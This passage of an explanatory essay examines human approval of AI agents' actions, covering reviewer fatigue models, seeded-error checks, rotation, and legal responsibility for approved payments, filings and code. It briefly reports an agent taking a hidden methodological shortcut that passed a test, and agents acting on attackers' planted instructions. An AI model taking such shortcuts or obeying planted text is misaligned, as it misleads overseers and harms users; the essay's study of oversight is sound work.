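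Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced this mainly to a change in how readily people report a target, rather than a loss of the ability to see one. The finding is relevant to batch approval because looking for one forgery among 30 payment orders is much like screening a pile of suitcases. But a forged account number isn't hidden among overlapping shapes, and the employee can find it by comparing two numbers if the page shows both. The effect should therefore be strongest where the reviewer has to judge by eye, as with a long diff, and weakest where the page points to the field that matters.

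Research on security warnings shows that repetition dulls attention. Hossain and colleagues note that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A 2018 study by Anthony Vance and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a working week as they saw repeated warnings. Attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between workdays. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded phone permission warnings less and less. Warnings whose appearance varied kept more of their effect.

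Habituation has limits, though. A 2013 study of millions of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox, but about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. The design and kind of warning evidently matter a great deal. If an approval page looks the same for a 20-euro refund and a 4,200-euro payment to a new account, an employee is more likely to treat them alike.

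In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in batches over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first picked out claims where the test or treatment didn't match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses. According to a former Cigna doctor, a reviewer could then sign off 50 refusals in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

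Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and pays claims automatically when the diagnosis codes are right. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. (A patient could still receive the bill.)

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it doesn't show how long anyone thought about the rule behind a batch. If a doctor spends an hour deciding that a certain blood test isn't justified for a certain diagnosis, then applies that rule to 3,000 claims, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim. But the doctor has made one decision about a rule, and a record with 3,000 medical signatures misrepresents that. Similarly, a firm that lets an employee approve all invoices under 50 euros with one click would do better to record a rule.

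The Cigna doctors were also refusing claims, as the software had suggested, whereas the accounts agent suggests approval. In both cases, the quickest response is to accept the suggestion.

### A simulated tired reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* puts the effect of fatigue into a formula. In the version with a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25. After that, each further review lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent and stays there:

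reliability at the nth review = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

The reviewer would catch any harmful item in the first 25 places, 98 percent of those in 26th place, 60 percent of those in 45th, and 20 percent of those in 65th or later. If one harmful item is equally likely to be anywhere among 100, the overall chance of catching it is the average of the chances for each place. Those chances add up to 25 for the first 25 places, 23.4 for the next 39, and 7.2 for the last 36, so the average is 55.6 percent.

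If the reviewer takes the same 100 items in four sittings of 25 and recovers fully in between, the model gives 100 percent. Both results depend heavily on the assumed capacity, for which the paper also tried 10 and 50. The same calculation gives:

| Reviews before attention starts to fade | One sitting of 100 | Four sittings of 25, full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.6% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 55.6% | 100% |
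| 50 | 75.6% | 100% |

Recovery between sittings matters as much. If each break undoes only 15 of the 25 reviews' worth of tiredness, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 starts the second sitting as if they had already done 10 reviews, the third as if they had done 20, and the fourth as if they had done 30. The chance over all four sittings then falls to 85.7 percent. Vance and colleagues found at least partial recovery between workdays, which suggests that partial recovery is more realistic than a fresh start after every coffee break.

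The order of the items matters too. If software put the riskiest 25 first, the simulated reviewer would catch a harmful item among them every time, even in a single sitting. This requires a reliable way to rank items by risk, such as a rule that puts payments to new accounts first.

The paper's warning about overloading reviewers is also based on the formula. In a simulation with 125 invented agent actions and a reviewer capacity of 25, the reviewer and the software in front of them let through 57 percent of the dangerous actions when every action went to the reviewer. When only 64 percent of actions went to the reviewer, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. The paper acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed curve. Nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers.

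The curve also starts too high, because the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The model therefore predicts that none of Yan's participants, who saw at most 18 prompts, would have approved an overreaching action by mistake. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24 percent of harmful requests even with the best approval page, though each decided on only 12. A good part of the problem is present from the start, and shorter sittings can't remove that part.

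### Planted mistakes, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues list measures for keeping reviewers alert. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the measures on people who approve agents' actions.

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among the staged actions to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command used this method once per person, but a firm could use it continuously.

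For the accounts agent, a useful seeded error would be a payment order in which the supplier's account number differs by one digit from the number used in earlier payments. The software that sends orders to the bank must block this one even if the employee approves it. The firm should also tell the employee about the test right after the decision, before anyone phones the supplier about a strange invoice.

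A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often an employee catches mistakes. If the employee catches eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. With 48 out of 60, the range narrows to 68 to 88 percent. At three a day, the firm would need 20 working days to plant 60, and if a proper check takes five minutes, the employee would spend 15 minutes a day on them. The firm also has to count how many good orders the employee refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every planted error.

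Planted mistakes may keep reviewers alert as well as test them, because they make errors less rare, and rarity caused the misses in Wolfe's experiments. His group later found that short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. The practice also made people readier to report a target, so reviewers would probably raise more false alarms. Whether this carries over from pictures to payment orders is unknown.

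The method tests only the mistakes that someone thought of planting. Employees who learn that the planted errors are always in the account number will check that field and neglect the rest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people tend to aim at the measure in this way, and that a record of missed errors is workplace surveillance that a manager could use against the employee. The planted errors should also be ones that nobody would dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were risky, and a reviewer can fairly object to failing a test on a borderline case.

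Signs of rubber-stamping are easier to collect from the approval software itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether people disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are high. These measures are ambiguous, since reviewers may also get faster as they become more skilled.

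Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. Yu and colleagues also recommend it, along with a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person. It suits habituation that builds up over months, which a short break probably won't cure. But it also takes people away from work they know well. An employee who has dealt with the printer supplier for five years will know that it never writes on Sundays, but a colleague rotated in won't. If people approve more because they rightly trust an agent that has improved, rotation loses that knowledge as well.

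Role separation means that the reviewer doesn't benefit from the approval. GitHub applies a narrow form of it by preventing the person who asked Copilot for a change from approving the result. Mitchell and colleagues would go further and remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, colleagues who reviewed each other's work had the same target, so they had little reason to delay a merge. Role separation removes an incentive to approve without scrutiny, but it doesn't make a tired reviewer more alert.

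A firm with one employee in the office cannot rotate reviewers or separate roles. It can still sort Friday's 30 payment orders by supplier, put payments to new or changed accounts first, and require a separate decision on each of those. If the remaining orders match earlier payments to the same accounts and no invoice appears twice, approving them all with one click is less risky.

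## Who is responsible when a person commits an AI-prepared action

Suppose the employee presses "Approve all" on Friday, and one of the 30 orders sends 4,200 euros to a fraudster instead of the printer supplier, which is still owed the money. Moral responsibility is about whether the employee deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. Liability to outsiders is about who has to pay the supplier, and courts can often settle that without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Discipline at work is about what the firm may do to the employee, such as issue a warning or demand part of the money.

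The answers can differ. The firm will almost certainly still owe the supplier, even if everyone was careful. The firm might also dismiss the employee, even though the owner had set a pace too fast for anyone to check the orders.

### Does the person who clicks own the result?

On one view, whoever commits an action is responsible for it, no matter who or what prepared it, because that person could have refused. Under this rule, the supplier knows whom to ask, and the employee has a reason to read before clicking. It also stops people from blaming software, which can't pay damages or lose a job. Agent makers tend to like this view. OpenAI told users in 2025 that "you're always in control" because ChatGPT's agent asks permission before consequential actions.

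*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a rule can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control over what the system did.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

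Another example is the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. According to Elish, regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so on paper only the crew could have failed. The accounts agent's approval software could leave the employee in the same position. It held the order, displayed it, matched the hash and paid what the employee had approved. If the owner asks only whether each part did its job, only the employee is left to blame.

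Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply the idea to AI agents. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it did, and can control it. Makers mostly supply the means to intervene, such as an approval button, because a button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. To show how much a person may have to read for a full check, they describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling about 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

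Their own evidence comes from a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the team noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. A correct-looking result can therefore hide a bad method, even from experts. The study doesn't show how often employers blame reviewers unfairly, because it covers one laboratory and the researchers' job was to find the agents' faults.

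People who hold the committer responsible can reply that nobody has to approve what they can't check. If reviewers escape blame whenever checking is hard, they benefit from taking on more than they can read. Spreading responsibility can also leave nobody responsible. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for agents' risks as shared among developers, the firms that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. Elish herself cites an older name for this, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no one answers for it.

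The other side can answer that refusing usually has consequences for the employee. Someone who holds back 20 of 30 orders every Friday will soon have to explain the late fees. Putting all the blame on the employee also puts the pressure on the wrong person. The firm could add a list of known accounts to the approval page in an afternoon, and the agent's maker could do it for every customer at once, but neither has much reason to if someone else takes the blame.

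A 2018 crash in Arizona shows why neither view is enough. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to Elish, the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That looks like a crumple zone, except that federal investigators also found that she had been looking at her phone. She deserved some blame, but so did Uber, for giving her a job that people do badly.

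A reasonable test for moral blame is whether this person could have caught this mistake with the page, the time and the authority they had. An employee who ignored a warning that the account was new could have caught it and is to blame. If the employee had only ten seconds and a line reading "Bank details verified", the blame moves to whoever designed the page or set the pace. The employee can still owe an explanation and help in getting the money back, even without being at fault.

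Elish's argument is about how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, not about legal liability. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose overdoses led to lawsuits against the manufacturer. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already traced the error to the software.

### Contracts

The main US text on contracts that software makes is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law for states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version of the central rule.

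Under section 14, two programs can form a contract for their users even if no person was aware of what the programs did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one if the person does something that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. The firm is therefore bound to buy the printers whether the agent orders them alone or the employee clicks, though staging helps the firm avoid a bad contract.

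The drafters explain in their comments that such a program is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In 1999 they expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition. Under another section, an email is usually sent when it enters a system outside the sender's control, so the reply to the supplier is legally unsent while it sits in the Drafts folder. It counts as received once the supplier's mail system has it, even if nobody reads it.

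UETA also covers slips. For example, an employee who types 300 printers instead of 30 into a supplier's automated shop can undo the order if the shop offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The employee must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The employee loses this right if a screen repeats the order and asks for confirmation.

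The rule covers only a person's own error. The drafters treat a program's error as a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If the agent wrote 300 and the employee approved it without looking, one side could call it the employee's error and the other a system error. If the agent itself clicks through the shop's confirmation screen, the shop will say that it offered a chance to correct the order, although no person saw the screen. The drafters had people at the keyboard in mind, and their text doesn't settle either case.

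The newer international text comes from UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, which adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that states consider it. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. Its main rules for an agent's contracts are these:

- A court may not refuse to recognise a contract only because no person reviewed the software's actions.
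- The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this.
- Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that.

The optional article would help if the agent offered 42,000 euros for printers that the seller had advertised at 4,200, because the seller would know something was wrong. It would probably help less if an employee had approved the offer, since the seller could reasonably assume the price was intended.

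In the guide published with the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) separates attribution from liability. Attribution links an action to a person instead of to the software. Other law determines what that person owes, and the user keeps any claim against the company that supplied the system. To identify the user in unclear cases, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By these criteria, the accounts agent's actions are attributed to the firm, not to the employee who happened to be in the office.

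Firms that want more certainty can write their own contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for this with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

### Papers that lawyers file in court

Courts hold lawyers most strictly to the rule that the person who commits an action is responsible for the result. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that existing law supports its legal claims or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. These duties apply regardless of who wrote the paper.

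In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the filing without checking it. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

In February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas fined lawyers in a patent case, *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a total of $12,000 over filings that contained AI-invented quotations and citations. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT received the largest fine, $5,000, but the judge also fined colleagues who had put their names on the work without verifying it. Their position was close to that of the employee on Friday afternoon, because they had approved a draft that someone else had prepared with a tool.

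The crumple-zone objection is weak here because a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a decision exists, has trained for years to do so, and may refuse to sign. Each of these is less true of someone approving 30 payments. Rule 11 also makes the law firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that in future cases it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent such filings.

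### Code for the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, require a person to sign for every contribution. The contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants says that an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything the agent wrote, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the agent and the model version.

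A kernel contributor working in their free time has no employer-imposed queue forcing them to send a patch they can't check. Maintainers can turn down a patch or stop accepting work from someone who keeps sending bad ones, so the contributor risks their reputation far more than their money. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty to the extent the law allows, so taking "full responsibility" for a bug doesn't mean compensating everyone whose server crashed. A false statement about copyright is more serious, because the copyright's owner has not agreed to that disclaimer.

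The rule is a limited model for other firms because it identifies a person who will answer for the code but sets no minimum for how carefully they must review it. If the employee at the small firm merges the parser fix under the same rule, it will be clear whom to ask when the parser fails. Whether the employee could have found the fault before merging depends on the diff and the tests.

### When a payment counts as authorised

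Whether a bank has to refund a wrong payment depends largely on whether the customer authorised it. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, regardless of who typed in the order. If the agent prepares the payment and the employee confirms it in the firm's banking app, the firm has authorised it.

For most online payments, the app also has to show the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code is valid only for that amount and payee. If the agent changes the payee's account after the employee has confirmed, the code is no longer valid. Banks may use other security for payment systems reserved for companies, so a firm that submits files through such a system can't assume this protection.

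If the account number was already wrong when the employee confirmed it, the firm, as the bank's customer, bears the loss. The bank has carried out the payment correctly if it used the number on the order, although it must make reasonable efforts to get the money back. Since October 2025, however, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer of any mismatch before the customer authorises a transfer. A bank that fails to do this must refund a payment that went wrong as a result. If it warned the employee and the employee continued, the firm still bears the loss. Companies may opt out of the comparison when they submit several payments together, and a firm with 30 orders on a Friday might have done so to save time.

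It is harder to decide whether a payment is authorised when the agent uses a login the employee gave it. The bank must refund unauthorised payments, and its log of the login isn't always enough to prove consent. But the bank can argue that the firm let the agent act on its behalf, or that handing over the login was gross negligence. Banks and business customers may also agree to drop some of the rules on proof and loss-sharing. A signed purchase mandate like the one described earlier would give both sides better evidence of what the user had allowed.

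In the US, federal Regulation E protects consumers against electronic transfers that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. This protection does not cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. A court could treat an AI agent like such a person or as the consumer's own tool, and either way the consumer would pay for an ordinary mistake, such as buying the wrong shoes. Responsibility is harder to decide when an agent follows an attacker's planted instruction, because the consumer chose the agent but never authorised the attacker. Business accounts fall under other rules, which depend mostly on the security procedure the bank and the customer agreed on.

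### What the law asks of makers and employers

All of these rules start from the person or firm that uses the agent. Some newer laws reach the companies behind it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had to pass national laws to implement it by then. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract.

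Under the directive, a user's approval can still affect how much the maker owes. Suppose a private user approves an agent's proposal to "remove duplicates", and the agent deletes the only copies of the family photos. Lost private data count as damage, but a court may reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, and the maker will surely argue that approving the deletion was a fault. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on what the approval page showed. If text planted by an outsider had caused the deletion and the agent was defective, the outsider's part in it would not reduce what the maker owes.

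The directive doesn't help the small firm, because only natural persons can claim and a purely financial loss such as a misdirected payment doesn't count as damage. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, so the firm has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier and on national law.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability and leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A maker can still argue that the person who approved the action was at fault, which is the argument that worries Elish. Under a similar article in UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse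 a party from the consequences of breaking a rule.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that reviewers are actually able to review. Makers of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must design them for effective human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes being able to spot anomalies, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output and override it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are nearly the same as the conditions that Passi and Singh list.

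These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices. Paying invoices isn't a listed use, so even then the duties wouldn't cover an agent that does this. They would cover the small firm if it also used an agent to rank job applicants and draft the rejections for the employee to send.

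*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper separate from Passi and Singh's similarly titled work, accepts that oversight is a necessary safeguard but argues that the Act's conception of it rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment, what overseers can know, and institutional responsibility. The duty to provide support and authority addresses part of this, if regulators enforce it. A firm that appoints a trained person and then sends them 500 drafts a day has met the duty only formally.

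The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A firm therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes.

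### The wrong payee

In the invented case, the supplier can demand its 4,200 euros from the firm, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt. (The firm may have an argument if the fraudster sent the invoice from the supplier's own hacked mailbox.) The supplier has no claim against the employee, who was acting for the firm and isn't a party to the contract. How the loss divides after that depends on how the payee came to be wrong:

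| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice was forged, and the employee approved the account on it | The firm | The payment was authorised, and the bank used the number on the order |
| The same, but the bank failed to make the required name check | The bank | It must refund a payment that went wrong as a result |
| The agent changed the account after the employee had confirmed the payment with the bank | The bank, if it paid without a valid code | The employee never consented to that payee |
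| The agent paid by itself with the employee's login | Disputed, often the firm | The bank will argue that the firm gave the agent access |
| A fault in the approval page showed the right account and sent another | The firm, which may then claim from the agent's supplier | The bank received a valid order, and the contract governs the rest |

The employee's position depends on employment law, which varies by country. German labour courts, for example, generally don't hold employees liable for slight carelessness, divide the loss between employer and employee after ordinary carelessness, and make the employee bear most or all of it only after gross negligence or intent. Approving 30 orders unread might look like gross negligence, but less so if the owner introduced the "Approve all" button, knew how many orders came in and allowed half an hour for them. Passi and Singh recommend that firms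 decide beforehand who may stop an agent or contest its output, and count the checking as part of that person's work. A firm that has done this is much more justified in disciplining an employee who skipped the check.

The firm most often pays, which seems right in general, since it chose the agent, set the pace and saves on wages. It can try to recover the money from the fraudster, who has usually emptied the account, or from an insurer. Its claim against the agent's supplier depends on whether the agent failed to do something the contract promised. Suppliers commonly use the contract to cap their liability and tell customers to review the output. If the firm had agreed to check all bank details, and the agent copied the account number correctly from a forged invoice, the supplier would have a strong defence. The firm would have a better case if the page showed "Bank details verified" when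 no software had verified them.

### What the approval record proves

An approval record like the one described earlier helps in most of these disputes because it ties the employee's login to one exact order and to the page displayed at the time. If the order that reached the bank had a different account number from the one approved, the employee is not at fault.

The record doesn't show who was at the keyboard. Under UETA, a firm can prove that a record was a person's act by showing that its security procedure works. A stronger procedure gives stronger proof, and the person can answer with evidence of forgery. A fingerprint on the employee's own phone is much stronger evidence than a shared office password, which proves little.

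Nor does it show that the employee read the order, so it is decent evidence of consent and poor evidence of fault.

A fuller record can support the employee as well as the firm. If the stored page showed three earlier payments to a different account, the employee had the information needed to catch the fraud. If it showed only the agent's summary, the firm had given them almost nothing to check the payment against. The timestamps can also show that the employee approved 30 orders in four minutes, and had done so every Friday for six months without anyone in the firm objecting.

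This requires that the employee can see the record. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the relevant logs, and the right to an independent assessment, before they adopt an agent, because otherwise they depend on the vendor's goodwill after an incident. The same problem exists inside a firm, where an owner who controls the only copy can produce the record of the click and leave out the page the employee saw, the queue and the pace of work. An employee who approves payments should therefore ask for access to all of these records before anything goes wrong.
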